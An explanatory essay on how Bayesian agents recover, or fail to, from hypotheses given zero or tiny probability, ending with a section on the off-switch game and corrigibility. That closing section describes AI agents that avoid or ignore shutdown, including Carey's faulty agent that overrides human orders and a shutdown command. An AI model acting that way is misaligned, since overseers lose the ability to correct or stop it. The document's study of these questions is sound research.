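# Keeping AI agents able to recover from hypotheses they gave near-zero probability

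## What Bayes' rule does with zero and tiny probabilities

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can represent and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. With enough evidence, it recovers from most bad starting guesses, but no evidence can raise the probability of a true hypothesis that it set to zero. If it instead gave the true hypothesis a tiny probability, it will recover, though this takes longer the smaller that probability was. This matters for AI agents because the neglected hypothesis may be that the agent is pursuing the wrong reward, or that it wrongly believes it is in a test.

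The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives a small example of the failure in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft textbook chapter. A robot inspecting boxes of widgets is told that eleven machines filled them. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. The robot has to judge which kind of machine filled the box in front of it. It tests fifty widgets, and all of them are defective. A human inspector would suspect that something else had gone wrong, but the robot only compares the two hypotheses it was given. Fifty defective widgets in a row have a probability of about 10^-24 if the box came from the one-in-three machine, and about 10^-39 if it came from one of the others. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that the box came from the one-in-three machine, and puts its chance of error at about one in 10^14.

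### Bayes' rule in odds form

The set of hypotheses an agent can represent and give probability to is its hypothesis class. The robot's class has two members: A, that one widget in three is defective, and B, that one in six is. The prior is the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence, here 1/11 for A and 10/11 for B, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence that actually arrived. Writing E for the evidence, Bayes' rule for two hypotheses is

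P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A defective widget is twice as probable under A as under B, so each one doubles the odds on A. A good widget multiplies them by 4/5. The robot started at 1 to 10, and fifty doublings took it to about 10^14 to 1.

We can add a hypothesis C, that the machine has broken and 99 widgets in 100 are defective, and give it a prior of zero. Its prior odds are then 0 to 1, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that multiplying these odds by any finite likelihood ratio still gives 0 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, probability zero is infinitely far down, and evidence moves the odds by finite steps. This is the reasoning behind Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give an empirical claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

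Bayes' rule applies only if the evidence has positive probability under at least one hypothesis that the agent has not ruled out. If the box turned out to contain a live frog, and A and B both gave that probability zero, the robot would have to divide zero by zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines updating only for evidence of nonzero probability. So an observation with zero probability leaves the agent with no rule to follow, rather than converting it to C.

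An agent can also come to assign zero probability to a hypothesis by updating, even if it started with a higher one. The encyclopedia describes updating in two steps. The probabilities of possibilities incompatible with the evidence drop to zero, and the rest scale up by a common factor until they sum to one. A robot that takes "this widget is defective" as certain therefore permanently rules out the possibility that the widget was sound and the gauge misread it.

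### How long a tiny prior delays learning

Jaynes fixes the robot by giving C a prior of 10^-6. For the first few defective widgets, the odds on A climb almost exactly as before. They peak at about ten to one after seven widgets and then fall. At the eleventh defective widget in a row, C becomes more likely than not, and by the fiftieth the odds on C are about 5 × 10^18 to 1. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, the corresponding section of the finished book, Jaynes compares C to a fire extinguisher, which plays no part until something very unexpected happens.

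Eleven observations overcame prior odds of a million to one against because likelihood ratios multiply. Their logarithms add, which makes them easier to count. Good's *Weight of Evidence* uses that term for the logarithm of the factor by which evidence changes the odds, and traces it to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten, but the bit, a factor of two, is more convenient here. Since 10^6 is about 2^20, a hypothesis with prior 10^-6 needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, or 20 observations that each favour it two to one. A hypothesis with prior 10^-30 needs about 100 bits, or 100 such observations. Making the prior smaller by a factor of 10^24 therefore requires only five times as many observations. For the inspection robot, a prior of 10^-30 on C would move the crossing point from the 11th defective widget to the 62nd.

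Real evidence rarely points the same way every time. Good's example is a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds on loading and any other face multiplies them by 4/5, so if the die is loaded, the average gain is only about 0.12 bits a throw. At that rate, a prior of 10^-6 takes some 170 throws to overcome and a prior of 10^-30 some 840. Good credits Turing with the result that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, and is zero only when no possible outcome would shift the odds. Whether the delay does harm depends partly on how often observations arrive. A hundred observations take ten seconds with a sensor that reports ten times a second, but a century for an agent that gets one clear signal a year.

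The same quantities can be used to score forecasts. A forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.72, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Over fifty defective widgets, hypothesis A has a total log loss of 54.9 nats and C has 0.5. The difference, 54.4 nats, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. C started 11.4 nats behind A, so it finishes 43 nats ahead.

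Log loss also puts an exact limit on how much a tiny prior can harm an agent's forecasts. An agent can forecast by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. The probability it assigns to any sequence of events is then at least the prior of C times the probability C assigns to that sequence. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of C by at most the logarithm of one over the prior, which is 13.8 nats for a prior of 10^-6 and 69.1 nats for 10^-30, however long the sequence is. A prior of zero has no such limit, and a forecaster that assigns probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

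### Four conditions that look alike

An agent that fails to believe a true hypothesis may be in any of four conditions, each of which needs a different fix. The inspection robot can illustrate all four in a case where the machine is broken.

If C is in the robot's hypothesis class but has a prior of exactly zero, the robot settles on A and stays there. It can still compute what C predicts, so the repair is to change one number, C's probability.

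When C has a tiny but positive prior of 10^-6, the robot is wrong for ten widgets and then corrects itself. Nobody needs to repair anything unless ten widgets is too long to be wrong.

*Absent from the hypothesis class.* In Jaynes's original story, the robot has no hypothesis that the machine is broken. It behaves exactly as it would with a zero prior, but it has no probability to change until someone formulates the hypothesis and works out what it predicts. Philosophers call a version of this the problem of new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn under which an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis keeps the probability ratios among its old ones. If two theories stood at 1 to 2, adding a third makes the ratio 1 to 2 to x, but the rule does not determine x.

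The true hypothesis can also be missing from a set in which every hypothesis has a positive prior. Suppose the robot considers only A, B and C, all with positive priors, and the machine makes 60 percent defective widgets. One good widget counts against C nearly as much as four defective ones count for it, and by Jaynes's calculation C gains ground in the long run only if more than about 79 percent are defective. The robot will therefore settle on the hypothesis that one in three widgets is defective.

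A hypothesis with nonzero probability still can't gain on a rival that predicts the same evidence. Suppose the robot also considers a hypothesis G, that the machine is fine but the gauge is broken and reads "defective" 99 times in 100 whatever the widget. C and G give every reading the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is always one. If G starts with a thousandth of the probability of C, it still has a thousandth however many readings the robot takes. Checking the widgets with a second gauge would help the robot learn which hypothesis is true, whereas giving G more prior probability would only change its opinion.

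For most problems, Jaynes preferred the credulous robot, which has no C, because its designers can control it better. He thought it dangerous to build a robot that might become sceptical on its own when told something true and startling. In his view, the designers have to foresee where doubt will be needed and supply the hypothesis.

### How a tiny probability becomes zero in practice

A designer who follows Jaynes's advice and supplies a small positive prior can still lose it in the software, most obviously through pruning. A program that tracks many hypotheses saves time by dropping the least probable ones, which have probability zero from then on. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a mild form of pruning for a robot that locates itself on a grid. It suggests spreading each cell's probability over nearby cells only, since a robot seldom moves far in one step.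 A bell-shaped model of motion noise would give a jump across the building a tiny positive probability, but this shortcut sets it to zero.

Rounding does the same thing less visibly. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 10^-16. If a program stores the probability of its main hypothesis and subtracts it from 1 to get the chance of being wrong, the result will be exactly zero once the evidence reaches about 54 bits. After fifty defective widgets, the inspection robot is eight short of that.

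Underflow happens when a number is too small for the format to hold and the computer replaces it with zero. The smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is about 5 × 10^-324, and repeated multiplication gets there quickly. Suppose the robot watches a machine of the better kind, with C starting at 10^-6. Each good widget cuts the odds on C against B by a factor of 83, and after about 216 widgets the stored probability of C is zero. If the machine then breaks, no run of defective widgets can raise it above zero. A program that stored the logarithm instead would hold a number near −746, and C could still recover, though it would take about 670 defective widgets in a row to draw level with A. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises logarithmic weights where probabilities are very small, and Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*,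 compute the likelihoods for their drone that way for numerical stability.

A particle filter, a method robots commonly use to track their own position, can lose small probabilities even if it computes with logarithms. The filter represents a belief by a limited set of guesses about the true state, called particles. At each step it moves every particle according to a model of the robot's motion, weights it by the likelihood of the new sensor reading, and then draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights. The beginner's guide *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) calls this Bayes' rule in sampled form. The random draw can leave unlikely regions empty. With a thousand particles, a region of probability 10^-6 has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none.

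Without the redrawing step, nearly all the weight ends up on a few particles. But redrawing only copies particles already in the set. In *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) describe how the losses compound until only a few distinct states remain, a problem called impoverishment. Their planner stops the losses from accumulating by generating new particles at every step from a learned summary of the belief. They acknowledge that a single update that loses most or all of the belief's support can still be irrecoverable, though in practice they find this only in extreme cases.

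The kidnapped robot problem is roboticists' standard test of recovery from a confident but wrong belief. After a robot has worked out its position, someone carries it to another place without its sensors registering the move. Fox, Burgard and Thrun, in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011), note that recovery is often harder here than for a robot with no initial estimate of its position, because the kidnapped robot starts from a belief centred on the wrong place. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar ran the test on a simulated drone. A standard particle filter took 16.9 seconds to locate the drone again, while their modified filter, which scatters random particles over the whole map when the readings stop fitting, took 2.9 seconds. They compared the filters in a single scenario, and the modified filter also discards suspect sensor readings. But the random particles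 began to appear just when the fit collapsed, and Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar credit them with the difference. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) describes a simpler version as common practice, in which a set share of the particles is drawn from a broad distribution at every step. This share is a form of reserved probability, which is belief held back from the main model.

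In trials with moving obstacles and no kidnapping, however, a filter that added random particles without screening its readings did worse than the standard filter, because the obstacles produced odd readings that triggered false recoveries. On one course its average error was 73 centimetres, compared with 12 for the standard filter. The standard filter underestimated its error in those trials. It gave an uncertainty of 4 to 5 centimetres while its error reached 12, so its output gave no sign that it was wrong.

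Screening the readings can also hinder recovery. Fox, Burgard and Thrun point out that a filter that uses its current belief to decide which readings to accept may reject the ones that would expose a mistake. The drone's filter shares this weakness. It injects no random particles when it rejects all four range readings, and Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar acknowledge that a large position error could therefore delay recovery. Rejected readings cannot raise the probability of the true position, even if that probability is already adequate.

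## Whether a rational agent may give a possibility zero probability

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving at least a little probability to any claim that logic alone can't settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A probability of one in a million is enough, but if you start at zero, you won't change your mind even if astronauts return with samples of the cheese.

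The rule against zero probabilities is harder to follow than it looks. Lindley imagines a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit even odds. Spreading probability over every possible bias of the coin fixes this, but the scientist could then see zeros and ones alternate a thousand times and still think either digit about equally likely to come next. A model in which each digit depends on the previous one can learn the alternation, but not patterns that span three digits. Each model gives zero probability to a pattern that the next one can learn.

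Philosophers have defended a stronger norm called regularity. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states that under this norm a rational agent gives a claim probability zero only if it is certain the claim is false. Lindley required positive probabilities only for quantities with finitely many values, but regularity covers every possibility, even when there are infinitely many.

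The norm also depends on what counts as possible. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, rejects logical possibility as the standard, because "Clinton is the number 17" is logically consistent but should still get probability zero. Counting every way the world could have been as possible doesn't work either, because there could have been a world without thinking beings, but an agent thinking about the question knows that this is not the actual world. The most plausible version of the norm covers only possibilities that the agent has not ruled out, and Hájek argues that even this fails.

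### The arguments from learning and betting

The philosopher David Lewis argued that an agent with zero probabilities would be unreasonably stubborn. Easwaran sets out the argument in steps:

1. If A has probability zero, so does "A and B", for any B.
2. An agent that learns B replaces P(A) with P(A given B).
3. P(A given B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B).
4. So an agent that gives A probability zero will never come to believe A, whatever it learns.
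5. For any possibility that a reasonable agent has not ruled out, some evidence would lead it to believe that possibility.
6. So a reasonable agent gives no such possibility probability zero.

Easwaran rejects step 3. Karl Popper proposed treating conditional probability as basic, with the rule that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B). If P(B) is zero, this equation holds for any value of P(A given B). An agent that gave A probability zero could therefore become nearly certain of A by learning some B that it had also given probability zero. It would even have a rule to follow if it found a live frog in a box of widgets. If someone objects that nobody ever observes an event of probability zero, Easwaran replies that an agent is then not being stubborn when it disbelieves a claim that only such an event could support.

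This reply helps the inspection robot only a little. Suppose the robot gives zero probability to the machine being broken, and therefore also to seeing a snapped drive belt inside it. Seeing the belt could then change its mind. A sequence of fifty defective widgets could not, because the robot's other hypotheses gave that sequence a small positive probability, so the ordinary formula applies and the probability of a broken machine stays at zero. Most of what a robot observes also had some positive probability beforehand, so Lewis's argument still counts against giving an ordinary hypothesis zero probability.

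Brian Skyrms uses a betting argument against giving a possibility zero probability. If an agent gives A probability zero, it should regard $0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. But by giving the ticket away, it risks a dollar with no chance of gain, and no rational agent would call that fair. Easwaran answers that a probability determines what the agent should do only at prices above or below the one it implies. At exactly that price, the agent can consider which outcomes are possible and refuse the bet. The standard betting arguments for the laws of probability still work, because a tiny adjustment in price makes each fair bet favourable.

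Hájek draws a more radical conclusion from a similar case. One option pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on the midpoint of a line, and the other pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but the first could turn out better and can't turn out worse. Hájek takes this as a counterexample to expected utility theory as usually interpreted.

A tie-breaking rule is of little use to an agent whose precautions cost money. If a second gauge costs one cent, a robot that gives zero probability to its gauge being faulty will not buy another, however much damage a fault could do. A positive probability doesn't by itself make the robot cautious, because at a probability of 10^-12 it will pay the cent only to prevent more than ten billion dollars of damage.

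### Too many possibilities

The main objection to regularity is that there can be too many possibilities for each to have a positive probability. Suppose a dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, and every point has a positive probability. At most one point can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general at most n − 1 above 1/n, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive number is above 1/n for some n, so going through n = 2, 3, 4 and so on would list every point. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can include every point on the line. If probabilities are real numbers, all but a countable set of points must therefore have probability zero, even though the dart can land on any point.

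A set that can be listed avoids this problem, because its members can have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, though these are unequal. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) describes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If each number has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of some finite collection of numbers will add up to more than 1.

Easwaran gives a similar example from physics. Experiments leave a range of possible values for a constant such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. A physicist cannot rule out any exact value in that range, but also cannot give every one of them positive probability.

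Lewis and Skyrms replied that probabilities could be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had made such numbers rigorous in the 1960s with a system called the hyperreals, which Bernstein and Wattenberg used to give a positive probability to every point where the dart could land. Hájek responds by imagining a dart thrown at a line of hyperreal numbers. Each point on it lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability must be smaller than every positive infinitesimal, and is therefore zero. More generally, Alexander Pruss proved that if there are more possibilities than available probability values, some possibility must have zero probability.

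Hofweber (2018) argues in *Cardinality Arguments* that these arguments are mistaken because a defender of regularity can choose a richer number system whenever the set of possibilities grows. Hájek objects that standard probability theory fixes the available values before anyone chooses the possibilities.

Timothy Williamson argues against infinitesimal probabilities using coin tosses, without needing larger and larger sets. Someone tosses a fair coin every second forever, and starts tossing a second coin one second later. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin is also fair and tossed forever, so its probability of always landing heads is p too. Its tosses happen at the same times as the first coin's from toss two onwards, so the probability that those tosses of the first coin all land heads should also be p. But the first coin always lands heads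 only if toss one lands heads as well, so the probability of that is p/2. So p = p/2, and p must be zero. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny one of these equalities, as Weintraub does.

Easwaran adds that no physical agent could have a particular infinitesimal probability for an ordinary claim. An agent's beliefs depend on physical facts, which real numbers can presumably describe. But without the axiom of choice, set theory cannot prove that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists, and Easwaran argues that the link between brains and beliefs is not complex enough to need that axiom. A simpler problem matters more for a learning agent. Ordinary evidence multiplies the odds by a finite factor, so an infinitesimal prior stays infinitesimal and the agent is no more able to recover than if the prior were zero.

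Easwaran and Hájek both prefer to accept zeros and treat conditional probability as basic. The chance of hitting the midpoint is then zero, but its probability given that the dart hit either the midpoint or the point 1/3 can still be one half. Conditional probability also distinguishes the possible from the impossible, since the midpoint has probability one given "the midpoint or a contradiction". In *Not staying regular?*, Thong (2025) identifies a drawback of such an approach. Thong proves that if probabilities are real-valued, and two principles hold about how they and the relations between events determine an agent's comparative confidence, then at least one of two particular rankings of the events in a lottery over the whole numbers is ruled out. Thong finds it plausible that a rational agent could hold either ranking.

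A more modest reply requires positive probability only near each point. For continuous quantities, Lindley suggested giving some probability to every interval, however short. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that ordinary probability measures can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that come up in science. This is usually adequate for an agent, because instruments measure quantities only to within an interval. If the inspection robot spreads its prior evenly over all defect rates and finds r defective widgets among n, its probability that the next one is defective is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If 60 percent of the machine's widgets are defective, this forecast approaches 60 percent, whereas the forecast of a robot that considers only three rates settles on one in three. The hypothesis that the rate is exactly one in three still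 has probability zero after any number of widgets, so a designer who cares about that exact value has to give it a positive probability of its own.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Greco objects to regularity for a reason that does not involve infinity. An agent that gives every coherent hypothesis some probability, including the hypothesis that it is a brain in a vat, has to keep track of an enormous number of them. George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so no known method performs it efficiently in every case. Greco suggests that a limited agent first picks a small set of possibilities relevant to its problem and then uses probabilities within that set. Whether the agent is open-minded then depends on how it chooses the set.

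If the agent later wants to add a hypothesis, it has no probability left to assign, because the probabilities of its old hypotheses already sum to one (Romanovskiy, 2022, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*). For example, a physicist who had divided all belief among nineteenth-century theories would have had none left for general relativity.

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed to hold some probability back in a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the hypotheses seriously proposed so far is true. The difficulty is its likelihood. To find how probable fifty defective widgets are if "something else" is going on, the robot would have to average over every unformulated hypothesis, weighting each by a probability that nobody has assigned. Write τ for the catch-all's prior and x for its likelihood. The posterior of hypothesis A is then

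P(A) × P(E given A) / [P(A) × P(E given A) + P(B) × P(E given B) + τx]

Suppose τ is one in a million. If "something else" makes every widget defective, the catch-all ends up about 8 × 10^18 times as probable as A. If it makes one widget in three defective, as A does, the catch-all ends up about a hundred-thousandth as probable as A. The robot can still compute the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, because both have the same denominator, but it can't compute either probability. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a distribution for "something else", which turns the catch-all into the reserve component of a mixture prior.

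In the vocal version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the prior τ and likelihood x of hypotheses not yet formulated remain unspecified symbols in every calculation, and a new hypothesis takes its prior out of τ. In a chapter of *Bayesian learning* written with Tom Sterkenburg, de Heide (2021) objects that an indefinite τ sets no clear limit on how much prior probability a new hypothesis may take. The silent version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the current set of hypotheses. The agent gives a new hypothesis any posterior p it likes and multiplies the posteriors of the others by 1 − p. It never assigns a probability to the truth being in that set.

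Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that none of these versions guarantees that the agent will converge on the truth, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Convergence can fail when new hypotheses that fit the past too well keep arriving. Suppose a coin is fair, and after every ten tosses someone proposes that it was bound to produce exactly the sequence seen so far, followed by heads forever. After a hundred tosses, the likelihood ratio favours such a proposal over the fair-coin hypothesis by about 10^30 to 1. The next tails refutes it, but someone makes a new proposal after the next ten tosses.

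Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, the forward-looking version, gives a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The agent sets the hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability that the agent itself gave those data, and limits its prior to the probability left in the catch-all. Each new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to its prior, and can gain probability only by predicting later data. If the inspection robot thought of a broken machine only after fifty defective widgets, and gave that explanation a prior of one in a million, it would need 13 more defective widgets before it favoured it. Even a good theory such as general relativity would get no credit for explaining the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had measured long before. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open when an agent should look for new hypotheses. Tests of whether all its current ones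 are failing address that question.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, which does not use a catch-all. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the same ratios among the probabilities of everything it could already describe. Romanovskiy says the rule is appealing because it changes the agent's probabilities as little as possible, which is also why Bayes' rule is attractive for new evidence. But Romanovskiy denies that reverse Bayesianism always holds, building on a counterexample by Steele and Stefánsson.

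The inspection robot shows how such a rule can fail. After fifty defective readings, the robot thinks it about 10^14 times as likely that the one-in-three machine filled the box as that a one-in-six machine did. An engineer then mentions that the gauge may be stuck on "defective". If it is, the readings are no evidence about which machine filled the box, so the odds should return to roughly the original 1 to 10, and keeping the old ratio would be a serious mistake. A defender can reply that the old hypotheses assumed a working gauge, and that the ratio still holds under that assumption. This defence works only if the agent can tell what it had been assuming, and an agent that had never thought of a faulty gauge might not realise it had assumed a working one.

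### Doubt about logical claims

Cromwell's rule exempts logic and mathematics, but an agent with limited computing time doesn't know every logical fact. Lindley's example is the millionth digit of pi. Most people would give it a one in ten chance of being a 7, although a long calculation would show whether it is.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues extend the rule to such claims in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually establishes what follows from a set of axioms, while efficient computer programs buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. The agent is a logical inductor if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Logical inductors are therefore non-dogmatic, meaning that if the axioms neither prove nor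 disprove a sentence, its price approaches a limit strictly between zero and one.

The proof of the first half uses a trading strategy. Suppose the axioms never disprove a sentence, but its price sinks towards zero. A program could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total, while the possible value of its shares would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices allow no such strategy, so the price cannot approach zero.

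There are only as many sentences as whole numbers, so the agent can give each one a positive limiting probability without running into the problem of the dart. Non-dogmatism also differs from Cromwell's rule in allowing temporary zeros. A logical inductor may give an open sentence zero probability on any finite number of days and still recover, which a Bayesian agent cannot do. But non-dogmatism constrains only the limit, so it sets no deadline for the probability to rise.

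### Certainty about reaching the truth

An agent could give every hypothesis a positive probability and still be dogmatic about its own ability to learn. Under standard assumptions, a Bayesian agent is certain, with probability one, that its beliefs will converge to the truth as data accumulate. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) argues that these convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they commit Bayesian agents to a kind of arrogance.

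Suppose an agent is considering a hypothesis about an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The agent is so open-minded that, whatever it has seen so far, some continuation would bring its probability for the hypothesis above one half and another would bring it below. Joining these two kinds of continuation alternately produces a sequence on which the agent keeps changing its mind forever. Almost all sequences are like this in the topological sense of size, yet the agent gives the set of them probability zero.

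A Bayesian can answer that topological size is a poor guide to probability. The set of sequences in which the proportion of ones converges is topologically negligible, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. This makes the agent's confidence look less absurd, but it doesn't explain why doubt would be irrational.

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the charge applies only to Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. An agent that requires this only for finite lists can give a positive probability to never reaching the truth, and Elga holds that even extreme humility of this kind is permissible. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) questions whether humility is the right word, because some of these agents give positive probability to evidence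 that would lead them towards certainty in a false hypothesis.

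## An agent that has ruled out errors in its reward model

An AI agent that plans towards a goal needs a reward or utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. If its designers write that function wrongly, they will want to correct the agent or shut it down. An agent that is certain of its function has a reason to resist, because it can't earn reward while it is off. One proposal for making agents corrigible (willing to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for them) is to leave them unsure what their reward is, so that they treat an order to stop as evidence about it. This fails if the agent gives zero probability to the mistake its designers made.

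### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the proposal as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human. It is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

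A human who knows U and chooses correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains the smaller of these two amounts:

P(U > 0) × E[U given U > 0]

P(U < 0) × E[−U given U < 0]

E stands for expected value. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

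*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, the expected value is 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for asking. The advantage of asking shrinks from 8 to 0.5, and it would be zero if Rob ruled out every negative value.

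A robot that is certain of U is indifferent between acting and waiting if it is also certain that the human will choose correctly. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot thinks the human might choose wrongly, it will not wait, because from its point of view the human can only make things worse.

They also consider a robot that is uncertain about U and faces a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

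σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the off switch. The first term is the value of the human's knowledge, and it disappears as σ² goes to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

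Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee that waiting is never worse depends on several assumptions. The human has to know U and choose correctly, and the robot has to receive that choice without error. Waiting itself must not reduce utility, the game has to last one round, and the robot must have no other way to learn about U.

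Neth shows that a small amount of error can break the guarantee. Suppose Rob puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability e. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e, while booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once e exceeds about 1.2 percent. A more confident Rob would stop at a lower error rate.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it could then ignore her. At an error rate of 2 percent, hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Wanting information from a human is therefore a weaker property than deferring to one.

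A designer could try to restore deference by making the agent give zero probability to misleading answers. This agent, too, would have ruled out something true. Neth objects that it would do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading. An agent that thinks it might fail to update by Bayes' rule may also turn it down, and that worry is reasonable because exact updating often takes too much computation.

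Other changes to the game also weaken deference. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to a hundred rounds. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a robot learns a human's reward by interacting with them. Suppose the robot proposes an action worth −1 and the human tells it to shut down. If another action might be worth 1, the robot does better by staying on and proposing that one next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, since a shutdown order then means that no other action is worth trying. But human error remains a problem, and if each question takes up the human's time, the best robot won't ask before every action.

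*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model with a boundedly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

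Neth accepts that Rob may be right to ignore Alice if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the reward correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they must instead specify a prior over rewards correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

### Carey's faulty agent

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when designers get this wrong. An agent has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action's reward is therefore either 2 or −50. The human orders one of the two actions, and the agent then decides what to do.

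There is a 90 percent chance that the agent has the correct formula and a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error. If there is a sign error, the agent believes that the reward for the risky action is 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. In both cases the agent is uncertain about θ, in line with the off-switch argument, but it gives zero probability to an error in the formula.

The faulty agent always takes the risky action. Its formula gives that action a reward of at least 2 and the safe one a reward of 1, so no belief about θ could make the safe action look better. The agent also learns nothing about θ from an order to take the safe action. It thinks the risky action is best for the human under both values of θ, so it treats the order as a mistake that was equally likely under either.

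Harm occurs when the formula is wrong and θ is 1. The probability of this is 10 percent times 50 percent, or 5 percent. The human then loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. After the agent chooses the risky action but before the payoff, the human can order it to shut down, which gives a payoff of zero. The faulty agent ignores this order as well, because it expects a payoff of at least 2 from continuing.

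The result changes if the designers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the agent disobeys. A sound agent obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty agent takes the risky action, but it then shuts down when ordered, despite its wrong beliefs, for a payoff of 0. With a 10% chance that the agent is faulty, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

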